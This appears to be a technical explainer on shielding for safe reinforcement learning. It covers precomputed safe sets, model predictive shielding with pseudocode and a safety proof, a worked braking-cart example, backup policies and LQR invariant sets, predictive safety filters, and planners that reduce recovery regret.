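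If obstacle positions are part of the state, one safe set covers all layouts, but each obstacle adds dimensions. An obstacle on a flat floor adds two coordinates, which raises a four-variable problem from 10⁸ grid points to 10¹². If the obstacle moves, its velocity adds two more variables, and the grid grows to 10¹⁶ points.

The same growth appears in discrete problems. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built a shield for a version of Pacman with one ghost, where the state contains the position and direction of both characters. There are 4,624 states, or 68 × 68, which suggests that each character has 68 combinations of position and direction. If so, a second ghost would bring the total to about 314,000. In Rieder and colleagues' highway simulation with variable speed, the shield's lookup table had 3,553 entries for two lanes and 232,216 for three. The three-lane computation took about 50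 seconds.

Designers can limit the growth in the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The Pacman map has 28 free cells that may or may not contain a coin, which gives up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins. Coins affect reward but not safety, so the shield leaves them out. Obstacles can't be left out this way because they do affect safety.

### Recent extensions

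Until recently, shielding lacked convenient software. Pranger and Könighofer know of only one tool, Tempest, that builds shields for probabilistic environments, and its users had to load its lookup tables into their training programs by hand. Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. It also covers games with other agents whose behavior is unpredictable, for which it assumes the worst case. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to do this, while the unshielded one was caught more and more often. Users still have to supply a model of the environment, except for a family of grid worlds that the library translates automatically. Pranger and Könighofer note that the tool is limited to small problems because it lists every state explicitly.

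Designers also rarely know the exact probabilities. If brakes fail in 10 of 100 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval like this for every transition and build the shield for the worst probabilities within the intervals. They prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe under those worst probabilities and no others. In their experiments, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce, while those based on the intervals met it. With too few samples, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement in the experiments used only 15 test episodes and three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence.

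Their method needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues instead collect data while the agent learns and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. In one task, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Its final policy crashed in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for an unshielded agent. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about as safe, at 4.5%, but the agent using it earned more than twice the reward. The shield does not fully protect training, because 5% of the time the agent picks a random action without checking it against the shield. Brorholt and colleagues found that without these unchecked actions, a cautious early shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe.

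Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, extend the deletion algorithm to continuous states with unknown dynamics. They assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and they estimate the weights from data. Because they choose the set to fit the data, the guarantee requires a fresh sample. They tested the shield on a version of Mountain Car with a grid of 200 × 30 points. With the shield, all 30 training runs had no safety violations for both learning algorithms they tried, compared with 9 of 30 without it. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. They tuned the confidence term by hand, so the 30 safe runs don't test the theoretical guarantee.

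Splitting a problem into parts can make it feasible to compute shields for larger problems. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the states into overlapping regions, compute a shield for each region and permit only the actions that all relevant shields allow. Their agents can't observe the state directly, so the shield has to track the set of states the agent might be in. For n states there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Computing a shield for a whole maze of only 101 states took 598 seconds, and splitting the maze reduced this to 55 seconds. In a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the undivided computation timed out, but the divided version finished in 4,601 seconds.

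| Work | What it adds | Size of the problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rieder and colleagues | explanations of the shield's decisions | up to 232,216 table entries |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | uncertain probabilities | 225 to 4,950 states |
| Brorholt and colleagues | updates during learning | 202 to 2,000 states |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | continuous states, unknown dynamics | 6,000 grid points |
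| Carr and colleagues | division into parts, hidden states | up to 49,235 states |

These problems differ too much to rank, but even the largest table has fewer than 250,000 points, compared with 10⁸ in the four-variable grid. The extensions do much more to reduce what the designer has to know than to increase the number of state variables.

Learned reachability methods replace the grid with a neural network that takes a state as input and estimates V. Training adjusts the network until the Hamilton-Jacobi condition roughly holds at a large sample of states. Memory then depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points, so the method can handle more variables. But the condition may fail between the sampled states. If the network outputs 0.1 m where the true value is −0.1 m, the shield approves a state from which no controller can keep the system safe. Ruling out such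 errors at every state would again require a proof about a neural network.

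## The run-time check, step by step

A precomputed set answers the safety question for a huge number of states, most of which the machine will never visit. While the cart is moving, its shield needs an answer for only one of them, the state that the learned policy's next action would produce. Three different questions could be put about the cart at that moment:

- Is the learned policy safe forever from here?
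- Does the next state lie in a stored safe set?
- Can the backup policy still keep the cart safe after one more learned action?

A learned policy can be unsafe to run indefinitely but safe to use for one more step. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall, moving at 9 m/s, and its learned policy always accelerates at 3 m/s². Left alone, the policy would drive the cart into the wall in just under a second. But each action lasts only 0.1 seconds, and after one action, full braking would still stop the cart 0.44 m short of the wall. A shield can therefore let the policy act for another step, even though an engineer who required a proof that the policy itself is safe would have to reject it.

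A stored set would also allow that step, but only if someone had already computed the set for this track. A run-time check doesn't need a stored set because it simulates the braking.

### Why a finite simulation is enough

Deciding whether the learned policy will stay safe forever is not easy, even from a single state. With a known starting state and no disturbances, there is exactly one trajectory, and simulating it will reveal any crash after finitely many steps. But if the trajectory is safe, the simulation never ends, so it can't confirm that the policy is safe.

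No general shortcut exists either. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by building neural networks that behave like a simple kind of computer called a two-counter machine. This machine is a numbered list of instructions with two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it ever reaches its final line, STOP.

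Schilling and Zimmermann turn any of these programs into a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs, for the current line number and the two counters. One pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the controlled machine takes the network's output as its next state. If the STOP line counts as unsafe, an algorithm that could always decide whether such a network stays safe could also decide whether the program stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. The safety problem is therefore undecidable even from a single starting state, with trivial dynamics and a network of six hidden layers. Schilling and Zimmermann had earlier found a similar encoding for decision-tree controllers.

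The proof relies on counters that can grow without limit. A real computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a simulated trajectory must eventually return to an earlier state and then cycle forever. But with four 64-bit variables, the first repetition could take up to 2²⁵⁶ steps.

The check on the backup policy simulates one trajectory and stops as soon as that trajectory enters an invariant set. The engineers have already proved that the backup policy keeps the system safe for all time from there, so the simulation only has to cover the finite stretch before the trajectory enters the set.

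The same method doesn't work for the learned policy because it has no known invariant set. Even if the policy stopped the cart, it might move it again a moment later. The run-time check uses only one action from the learned policy, which takes one pass through the network to compute. What the policy would have done afterwards doesn't affect the check.

The simulation is limited to N steps, so the check always finishes. If the backup policy hasn't reached the invariant set by then, the answer is no, even if the policy would have reached it in a longer simulation.

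When the number of steps is limited, checking what a system can reach is easier from a single state than from a whole region. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) deals with piecewise affine systems, in which each region of the state space has its own linear formula. A machine with linear dynamics controlled by a ReLU network is such a system. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether one given state leads to another within a fixed time. Deciding whether some state in one region leads to another region within a fixed time is NP-complete, and versions about all trajectories are co-NP-complete, even with only two state variables. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, also with as few as two variables.

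### The algorithm

Written formally, a state x is recoverable if the trajectory x₀ = x, x₁, x₂, … under the backup policy contains a state x_k, with k no greater than N, for which two things hold:

- x_k lies in the invariant set X_inv.
- x₀, x₁, …, x_k all lie in X_safe.

The shield tests this condition at every step. The pseudocode follows *Safe Planning via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), an earlier version of his paper on nonlinear dynamics.

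```
shield(x):
    u ← π̂(x)                        the learned policy's action
    if recoverable(f(x, u)):
        return u
    else:
        return π_backup(x)

recoverable(x):
    for k = 0, 1, ..., N:
        if x is in X_inv:       return true
        if x is not in X_safe:  return false
        x ← f(x, π_backup(x))       one simulated backup step
    return false
```

The shield gets an action from the learned policy and uses the dynamics f to compute the state that action leads to. It then simulates the backup policy from that state until the system reaches the invariant set, enters an unsafe state, or N steps pass. The shield uses the learned policy's action only if the simulation reaches the invariant set. The machine doesn't move until the simulation ends, so an action that fails the check has no effect on the system.

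Bastani's loop runs from 0 to N − 1, so a recovery that takes 19 steps needs N = 20 in his version and N = 19 here. He also calls the states in X_inv "stable".

If the learned policy picks its actions at random, as many do during training, the shield has to draw the action once and execute the one it checked. Drawing again after the check could produce an unchecked action.

### The proof

Bastani proves by induction that the shielded system never leaves the safe states. Let R be the set of all recoverable states. The proof shows, in two cases, that a system in R at one step is still in R at the next.

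In the first case, the check passes and the learned policy acts. The next state is the one the check has just shown to be recoverable, so it lies in R.

If the check fails, the backup policy acts from the current state xₜ. Since xₜ is in R, the backup policy's trajectory from xₜ reaches the invariant set in k ≤ N steps, passing only through safe states. If k is at least 1, the next state lies on that trajectory and is k − 1 steps from the invariant set, so it is also recoverable. If k is 0, the system is already in the invariant set and the backup policy keeps it there, so the next state is recoverable in zero steps.

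The argument also requires the system to start in R. Bastani makes the stronger assumption that it starts in the invariant set, which lies inside R. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) states the guarantee for any recoverable starting state, including a cart that is already moving but can still stop. Every recoverable state is safe by definition, so a system that stays in R stays safe for all time.

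The same guarantee holds even for an untrained network or one that always picks the worst possible action. R is an invariant set of the shielded system, but the shield never has to compute all of R because it tests states for membership one at a time.

This explains how a robot can stay safe forever without staying in one place. Bastani points out that proofs based on invariant sets usually require the robot to stay in a bounded region, which doesn't suit a machine meant to run or drive across open ground. A shielded cart can travel down an endless track because there is always a place not far ahead where it could stop.

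### Why refusing is always safe

A passed check shows that the next learned action is safe and that the backup policy can take over one step later and bring the system to rest. At that step, the shield checks the next learned action. If this check fails, the shield switches to the backup policy without another check, because the previous one already showed that the backup policy works from there.

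Bastani notes that designers can also add a timeout and treat an unfinished check as a failed one. The cart then brakes, which the previous check has shown to be safe. With a slow computer, the shield rejects the learned policy's action more often and the cart arrives later, but this doesn't cause a crash as long as the backup policy's action is ready when the control period ends. The cart meets this condition because its backup action is always full braking.

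Unlike a warning light, the shield acts while braking still works. An alarm that sounds when the cart can no longer stop comes one step too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise states that protection during operation requires a backup and a rule for switching to it, "not simply an alarm".

### The cart, checked every tenth of a second

The same cart, 10 m from the wall at 9 m/s, shows how one check follows another.

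At the first step, the learned action would move the cart forward 0.915 m and raise its speed to 9.3 m/s. The cart would then have 9.085 m left and need 9.3²/10 = 8.65 m to stop, so the action passes. A second such action would leave 8.14 m and raise the speed to 9.6 m/s, at which the cart needs 9.22 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action and brakes instead. The table shows the cart's motion until it stops.

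| Time | Distance left and speed | After one more learned action | Distance then needed to stop | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 10 m, 9.0 m/s | 9.085 m, 9.3 m/s | 8.65 m | approves |
| 0.1 s | 9.085 m, 9.3 m/s | 8.14 m, 9.6 m/s | 9.22 m | brakes |
| 0.2 s | 8.18 m, 8.8 m/s | 7.285 m, 9.1 m/s | 8.28 m | brakes |
| 1.4 s | 1.22 m, 2.8 m/s | 0.925 m, 3.1 m/s | 0.961 m | brakes |
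| 1.5 s | 0.965 m, 2.3 m/s | 0.72 m, 2.6 m/s | 0.676 m | approves |
| 1.6 s | 0.72 m, 2.6 m/s | 0.445 m, 2.9 m/s | 0.841 m | brakes |
| 2.1 s | 0.045 m, 0.1 m/s | 0.020 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.016 m | approves |
| 2.2 s | 0.020 m, 0.4 m/s | hits the wall | none is enough | brakes |

Between 0.1 and 1.4 seconds, the shield blocks the learned policy 14 times in a row. At 1.5 seconds the cart is slow enough that one more push does no harm, so the shield lets the learned policy act for one step. It does so again at 2.1 seconds. The cart then stops 4 mm from the wall, and the shield blocks the learned policy from then on.

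Under the assumptions of the proof, a 4 mm gap between the cart and the wall is as safe as a 4 m gap, because the dynamics are exact and nothing pushes the cart. The check does not take the size of the gap into account, so a designer who wants a larger one has to define the safe states more narrowly, for instance as those at least half a metre from the wall.

In the simulation, stopping from 9.3 m/s takes 19 steps, since each braking step removes 0.5 m/s. With a recovery horizon of 10, the check would have returned false for even the first action, because the cart would still be moving at 4.3 m/s after ten simulated steps, even though there was plenty of room to stop. With that horizon, a cart that starts at rest could never go faster than 5 m/s, however long the track.

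Lengthening the horizon never makes the check less safe. A state from which the backup policy recovers within 10 steps also counts as recoverable with a horizon of 20, so a longer horizon can only turn refusals into approvals. Beyond some length, it no longer changes any decisions. For the cart, this length is the number of steps it takes to stop from its highest speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports such a "sweet spot" in its experiments, past which a larger N has no significant effect.

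### Where the check can be wrong

If the model and the measured state are exact, the simulated recovery matches what would really happen, so false approvals are impossible. False refusals can still occur. Their causes include a horizon that is too short, as in the cart example, and a timeout.

The most important cause is that the check tests only one escape, the one the backup policy provides. If that policy only brakes, the check does not account for escapes by steering. What the shield allows therefore depends largely on how the backup policy and its invariant set are obtained.

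False approvals return when an assumption fails. Suppose wear has reduced the cart's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², but the model still uses the old value. At the first step, the check predicts a stop within 8.65 m and approves. The worn brakes need 10.8 m, and the cart hits the wall at 3.7 m/s. The algorithm cannot detect the mistake because it checks only simulated braking.

Errors in perception have the same effect. Bastani allows the surroundings to be unknown before deployment but assumes that the robot perceives obstacles accurately once it is operating. If a camera misses a crate, the simulation treats the crate's location as empty, and the learned policy, which uses the same image, may well be heading there. *Towards Safe World Models* calls this a common-cause failure, in which a safety filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can repeat the planner's error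 instead of catching it.

The designer must also be able to specify which states are safe. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) says that model predictive shielding and its successors all need a representation of the safe states. Such a representation is harder to write down for "not alarming to pedestrians" than for "at some distance from the wall."

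The loop can also miss a collision between steps, because it checks only the states at the end of each control period. At 9.3 m/s, the cart covers more than 0.9 m in one period, so two successive simulated positions could lie on opposite sides of a thin post. A designer can prevent this by testing the path between the positions or by treating the post as a metre thick.

### Compared with a precomputed set

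With a recovery horizon of zero (N = 0), the loop only tests whether the next state lies in X_inv, which is exactly the lookup shield that Bastani and colleagues describe. If X_inv contains only states in which the cart is standing still, this shield never lets the cart move. Precomputation addresses this by doing a great deal of work before deployment to make the stored set large, whereas a run-time check keeps the stored set small and uses simulation to check whether the system can reach it from further away.

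| | Precomputed safe set | Run-time check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States covered | all states in the set | the one state that the next action would produce |
| When the work is done | before deployment | at every step, within the control period |
| Cost | on a grid, exponential in the number of state variables; each lookup is then cheap | one learned action and up to N simulated backup steps per action |
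| New obstacles | recompute the set, or include obstacles in the state from the start | add them to the simulation when the sensors detect them |
| What is stored | a table, polynomial or network that describes the set | the dynamics, the backup policy and a small invariant set |
| Typical error | a boundary in the wrong place, through a coarse grid or a poor approximation | refusing because the one backup policy cannot recover within N steps |

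The amount of computation differs most for machines with many state variables. A grid for the quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points, while a run-time check with N = 100 takes about a hundred steps of the model, and adding a variable makes each step only slightly slower to compute. The check runs thousands of times over a long mission, but only for states that the quadrotor approaches.

Precomputed sets still have some advantages. They can permit a swerve that a braking-only check rejects, and they can handle rules about sequences of events. For example, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for the water tank enforces a rule about how long the valve stays open. For a run-time check, such a rule must be expressed in terms of safe and unsafe states, so the tank's state would have to include the time since the valve opened.

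### The 2019 experiments

Bastani tested the algorithm on the simulated cart-pole policy that was safe for the 200 steps of its training runs but not for 1,000. The policy had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole lean more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) from upright. The shield had a recovery horizon of 100. Each result is an average over 100 runs with random starting states.

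The paper's final version reports that the shield raised the safety probability on the longer runs from essentially zero to 100%. *Safe Planning via Model Predictive Shielding* gives 45% for the unshielded policy, measured as the chance that a random state from a run is safe. The near-zero and 45% figures are compatible if the final version counts whole runs, since a run in which the pole drops halfway through still contains many safe states.

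The longer runs took the cart further to the right than it ever went in training, to positions where the learned policy, in Bastani's words, "acts pathologically". The shield found, step by step, that the proposed actions led to states from which the backup policy couldn't save the pole. It didn't need to detect that the positions were unfamiliar.

Shielding made the learned policy safer but somewhat reduced its reward, which was the distance travelled. On the long runs, the shielded policy ended up using only the controller that holds the pole upright, so the cart stopped making progress. The unshielded policy travelled further, but unsafely. With a horizon of zero, the shield was just as safe, but the cart didn't advance at all. A horizon of 25 brought a large improvement, and the results for 75 and 100 differed little.

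The second task was a simulated bicycle that had to reach a target beyond two round obstacles, whose positions varied from run to run. When Bastani increased the obstacles' radius from 0.05 to 0.2 in the test, the learned policy's safety probability fell from 97% to 42%. The shield kept it at 100% with both obstacle sizes, without any new computation before the runs, which supports the claim that a run-time check can handle obstacles nobody planned for. But in about half of the runs with the original obstacles, the backup policy took over and the bicycle stayed where it was, probably because an obstacle blocked its path. With the enlarged obstacles, the shield used the backup policy almost all the time.

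These are two small simulated tasks with four state variables each. A hundred runs without a failure can't by themselves rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The proof has a small gap for the cart-pole, because Bastani computed the invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. The test used the same simulated dynamics as the check, so it couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

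Banerjee and colleagues later ran model predictive shielding on 13 simulated tasks, and the amount of reward lost depended heavily on the task. In the five tasks with fixed surroundings, the trained policies triggered the shield zero times on average. In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through small openings in two thick, rotating walls that surrounded its goal. In the version of this task where the agent could accelerate in any direction, the shield intervened about 240 times per episode, and the average return was −0.9. A variant of the method that takes the goal into account when planning recoveries had an average return of 13.0.

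To measure such losses, Banerjee and colleagues define *recovery regret*. In a state x where the backup policy takes over, the loss is

V*(x) − Q*(x, π_backup(x)).

V*(x) is the highest expected reward any policy could collect from state x. Q*(x, π_backup(x)) is the expected reward if the backup policy chooses the next action and the best possible policy chooses all later ones. Recovery regret is the average of V*(x) − Q*(x, π_backup(x)) over the states the system visits, with the difference counted as zero wherever the learned policy stays in control. Braking may lose no reward when a cart's only alternative is to hit the wall, but the loss is large when an agent backs away from an opening it could have passed through.

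In many of the tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened more often as training went on. The learned policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so it kept running up against the walls. Each time, the backup policy pushed it back from the opening, so it had little chance to learn how to get through. By the end of training on the hardest task, most runs never got past the first wall.

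## How the backup policy decides which states pass

In the hardest of the 13 tasks, there were safe ways through the openings in the walls, but the backup policy could only push the agent back. Any shield whose run-time check relies on a single backup policy will reject a state if that policy fails there, even if a different controller could have kept the system safe.

Suppose a car is driving towards a crate that blocks part of the road. Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at the same rate. To miss the crate, it has to move 1 m to the side, which takes √(2 × 1/5), or about 0.63 seconds.

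| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered during the swerve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 9 m/s | 8.1 m | 5.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 12.6 m |

If the car is moving at 20 m/s and the crate is 30 m ahead, a shield whose backup policy can only brake rejects the state, even though the car could easily swerve around the crate. The swerve counts as a recovery only if the road beyond is free, because the car still has to straighten out and stop there. At 5 m/s, braking is the better option. A designer can have the shield simulate both policies and approve the action if either succeeds, as long as the shield then uses the policy that succeeded.

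A backup policy can also perform its manoeuvre too weakly. If the designer limits braking to 3 m/s² for comfort, a car at 9 m/s needs 13.5 m to stop instead of 8.1 m, and the shield refuses every state where the car has between 8.1 m and 13.5 m of room. Kim and colleagues warn that a poor or overly aggressive backup policy shrinks the set of recoverable states. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which deals with navigation among hidden moving obstacles, lists two practical designs: a controller that keeps a car in its lane and one that steers towards a designated recovery region.

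### The recovery policy

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. The *recovery policy* drives the system towards a *safe equilibrium*, a safe state x with an action u that keeps the system there, so f(x, u) = x. A stationary cart with its brakes on is one example. Once the system is close enough to the equilibrium, a *stabilising controller* takes over and holds it there.

The recovery policy does not have to be proven safe, because the shield blocks the learned policy's action whenever the simulated recovery fails. The recovery policy can therefore be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Bastani and colleagues point out that their algorithm ensures safety with any recovery policy, and that a better one only improves performance.

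For some machines, the recovery policy is obvious, such as braking hard in a car. For others, Bastani trains it on the situations it will face. He runs the learned policy from a random initial state for a random number of steps and, if the resulting state is safe, uses it as a starting state for training. The reward increases as the system gets closer to the nearest safe equilibrium. For the cart-pole, the recovery policy was a network of the same size as the learned policy.

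The backup policy that takes over must be the same one that the shield simulated. If engineers update its weights while the machine is running, the last check doesn't apply to the new version. They have to keep the old version available until the new one passes a check from the current state.

### Certifying the region around rest

Once the system is in the invariant set, the stabilising controller has to keep it safe for all time. For the cart-pole, the invariant set can't consist of equilibrium points alone, because a tiny push topples an upright pole and a simulated recovery would almost never end exactly on one of those points. The designer needs a small region around each equilibrium and a controller that provably keeps the system inside it.

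Bastani first replaces the dynamics near the equilibrium with a linear approximation. A standard controller for linear dynamics, the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), minimises a total penalty that grows with the squares of the distance from the equilibrium and the control effort. Its action is a fixed matrix multiplied by the deviation from the equilibrium.

The LQR also provides a candidate Lyapunov function, W(x), which is the total future cost from state x. Each step incurs part of that cost, so W falls at every step of the linear model. The true dynamics differ from the linear model, so the designer still has to find how far from the equilibrium W keeps falling.

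A made-up system with one variable p shows how this works. Its next state is 1.2p + p³ + u, and it is safe while p lies between −1 and 1. Without control, any deviation from 0 grows. Near 0 the cubic term is negligible, and for suitable cost weights the LQR is u = −0.7p. The controlled system then moves from p to

p′ = 0.5p + p³.

According to the linear model, the deviation halves at every step from any starting point. In reality, a start at p = 0.8 leads to 0.91 and then to 1.21, which is unsafe. The cost W is proportional to p², so we can use W(p) = p². W doesn't rise as long as 0.5 + p² is at most 1, so the set of states with p² ≤ 0.5, or |p| up to about 0.71, is invariant.

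With several variables, nobody can read off the answer this way, and a sum-of-squares program takes over. It searches for the largest c, together with a polynomial λ that is never negative, for which

W(p) − W(p′) + λ(p)(W(p) − c) ≥ 0 for every p.

Inside the set W(p) ≤ c, the last term is zero or negative, so W(p) must be at least W(p′). In the example, c = 0.5 and λ(p) = p⁴ + 1.5p² make the left side zero for every p, which proves the claim. A similar condition guarantees that the whole set is safe. The solver may find a smaller c than the true maximum, but any set it returns is invariant for the polynomial dynamics it was given.

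This is ahead-of-time verification, which is hard to do for the learned policy. It is feasible here because the controller is a matrix instead of a neural network and the region is small enough for the linear model to be nearly right.

The cart-pole behaves the same wherever the cart is on the track, so Bastani needed only one such proof. He computed the region for one position and shifted it to the others.

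The proof requires polynomial dynamics, or an approximation by polynomials. Bastani and colleagues avoid this with a bound on the error of the linear model. Suppose the linear model says that the controlled system's distance from the equilibrium shrinks at each step to at most α times its previous value, where α is less than 1. Let Δ(r) be the largest error of this model within distance r. A ball of radius r around the equilibrium is then invariant if

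αr + Δ(r) ≤ r.

Without disturbances, the error bound grows with r², so the condition holds for any sufficiently small ball. The designer has to know a limit on how sharply the dynamics and their slopes can change. Bastani and colleagues had no formula for the dynamics of two simulated legged robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, so they had no such limit. They instead used a heuristic to estimate the invariant sets from samples, so there is no proof that the stabilising controller keeps these two robots safe.

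*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* assumes "privileged access" to a linear backup policy and a matching invariant set, so the designer has to supply both.

### Machines that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot come to rest in the air because it stalls if it slows down too much. But the proof of the run-time check requires only an invariant set, not a resting state, and Kim and colleagues state the requirement in this general form. In their highway example, the backup policy moves the car into a designated free lane, where it keeps driving.

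An aircraft could use a holding pattern in the same way. A small drone flying at 20 m/s and banked at 30 degrees turns in a circle of about 71 m radius. If the whole circle lies in free airspace, the drone can stay on it, so the recovery policy has to bring the drone to such a circle. The designer then has to certify a region around an entire orbit instead of a single point. The shield would also keep the drone out of a valley too narrow to turn in, unless the recovery policy could fly it out of the other end and circle there.

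Even a holding pattern is invariant only if the model leaves out fuel. If the state includes fuel, the aircraft has to be able to reach a runway. Similarly, Bastani treats a hovering quadcopter as being at equilibrium, but if the state includes battery charge, only a landed quadcopter is at equilibrium.

Stopping doesn't always keep a machine safe. Kim and colleagues simulate a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through it at twice the robot's top speed. A robot that stops in the hallway gets hit, so the invariant set consists of a side pocket and the goal region.

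### Searching for a recovery plan at each step

Instead of simulating a ready-made recovery policy, a shield can search for a recovery plan whenever it needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call their version a *predictive safety filter*. At each step, it solves an optimisation problem with a planned sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} as the unknowns:

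minimise the distance between u₀ and the learned policy's action, subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for every step of the plan,
- every state and action in the plan respects its limits,
- x_N lies in a terminal set, from which a known controller keeps the system safe forever.

If some plan starts with the learned policy's action, the distance is zero and the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the closest action for which a plan exists.

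At the next step, the filter solves the problem again. If it finds no N-step plan, the remaining N − 1 steps of the previous plan are still valid, because with an exact model the system is where that plan predicted. The filter can then shorten the horizon by one step at a time until the system reaches the terminal set. A failed search is therefore as harmless as a failed check in model predictive shielding.

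The first gain is that the search can consider braking, swerving or a combination of the two, so it can approve states that a braking-only check rejects. The second is that the filter can adjust an action instead of replacing it. In the earlier cart example, when the cart was 9.085 m from the wall at 9.3 m/s, the shield rejected the learned policy's acceleration of 3 m/s² and braked at the full 5 m/s². A predictive safety filter with a horizon of 20 steps would brake at only 2.6 m/s², the mildest braking that still leaves room to stop. But this uses up the entire margin, so the cart must brake fully from then on.

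The optimisation problem is hard to solve within the control period. If the dynamics and all limits are linear, the problem is *convex*, which means that a mixture of two valid plans is also valid. A solver that keeps improving its plan then can't get stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours, and it can reliably detect when no plan exists. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem non-convex, because averaging two action sequences no longer averages the resulting trajectories. Obstacles do the same. Passing a crate on the left and passing it on the right may both be safe, but the average of the two plans hits the crate. The solver may then miss a plan that exists, and the filter intervenes unnecessarily. Simulating a fixed recovery policy avoids this problem because it involves no search.

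Wabersich and Zeilinger solved a nonlinear problem in real time. A policy had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going past 185 degrees. The filter's plans covered 20 steps and ended near the hanging position, where the motor could safely switch off. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without violating any limits, but the same policy violated them when run without the filter. A pendulum has only two state variables, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on systems with more.

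The pendulum model came from data, so the plans also had to allow for prediction errors. The filter tightened the limits a little more for each later step of the plan. With the values used in the experiment, the tightening reached 38% by the twentieth step.

If the system deviates from its predicted behaviour by more than the filter allows for, there may be no valid plan, and the rest of the previous plan may no longer work either. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations can make such a filter fail and put the system at risk. They add a second optimisation problem that permits violations of the limits but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the system back to states from which the original filter works, though the system may violate some limits in the meantime.

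### Recoveries that also make progress

A filter that stays as close as possible to the learned policy's action still doesn't consider which recovery is best for the task. *Dynamic model predictive shielding*, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose to reduce recovery regret, does. It uses the same run-time check as before, but when the check refuses an action, a planner looks for a replacement that earns a high reward. From the current state s₀, it searches for the actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximise

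R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

R is the reward for one step. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Q is an estimate, learned during training, of all the reward that follows. It lets a planner that looks only a few steps ahead account for rewards beyond those steps. In an example from the paper, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planning horizon, but one leads through a puddle further on. The planner picks the dry route because Q is lower on the route with the puddle.

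Every state in the plan has to be recoverable under the original backup policy. The shield executes only the first action and plans again at the next step. If the planner finds no such plan, the backup policy acts. Either way, the next state is recoverable, so the safety proof still holds.

This also means that the planner doesn't enlarge the set of recoverable states; it only improves the action taken after a refusal. With a braking-only backup policy, the planner can steer the car around the crate, but only at speeds and distances from which the car could still stop, so the swerve at 20 m/s remains forbidden.

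Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret is at most of order γⁿ when the planner has unlimited time to search. The planner counts the first n rewards exactly, so only the last term can be wrong. If Q is off by at most B, the planner may overrate its own plan by up to γⁿB and underrate the best one by the same amount, so its plan is worse than the best by at most 2γⁿB. B must be finite, which holds if, for example, rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. Under different assumptions that allow an unbounded state space, the bound is of order nγⁿ.

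The argument assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best plan. If that plan passes through states from which the backup policy couldn't recover, the planner has to reject it, and the bound doesn't cover the resulting loss.

The bound also shrinks slowly as the planning horizon grows. In the experiments the planner looked five steps ahead. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, five steps shrink the bound by only about 5% (γ⁵ ≈ 0.95), and halving it would take 69 steps. The exponential decay therefore can't explain much of the improvement, which more likely comes from the planner pursuing the goal that the backup policy ignores. In a test of different depths, an agent with a short horizon eventually performed as well as the others, although planning only one step ahead didn't work.

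The planner also changes what the agent learns. During training, an action that triggers the shield receives a large penalty, and the agent's training data include the planner's replacement and its reward. The learned policy can therefore learn the planner's way around an obstacle, whereas ordinary model predictive shielding only gives it examples of the backup policy retreating.

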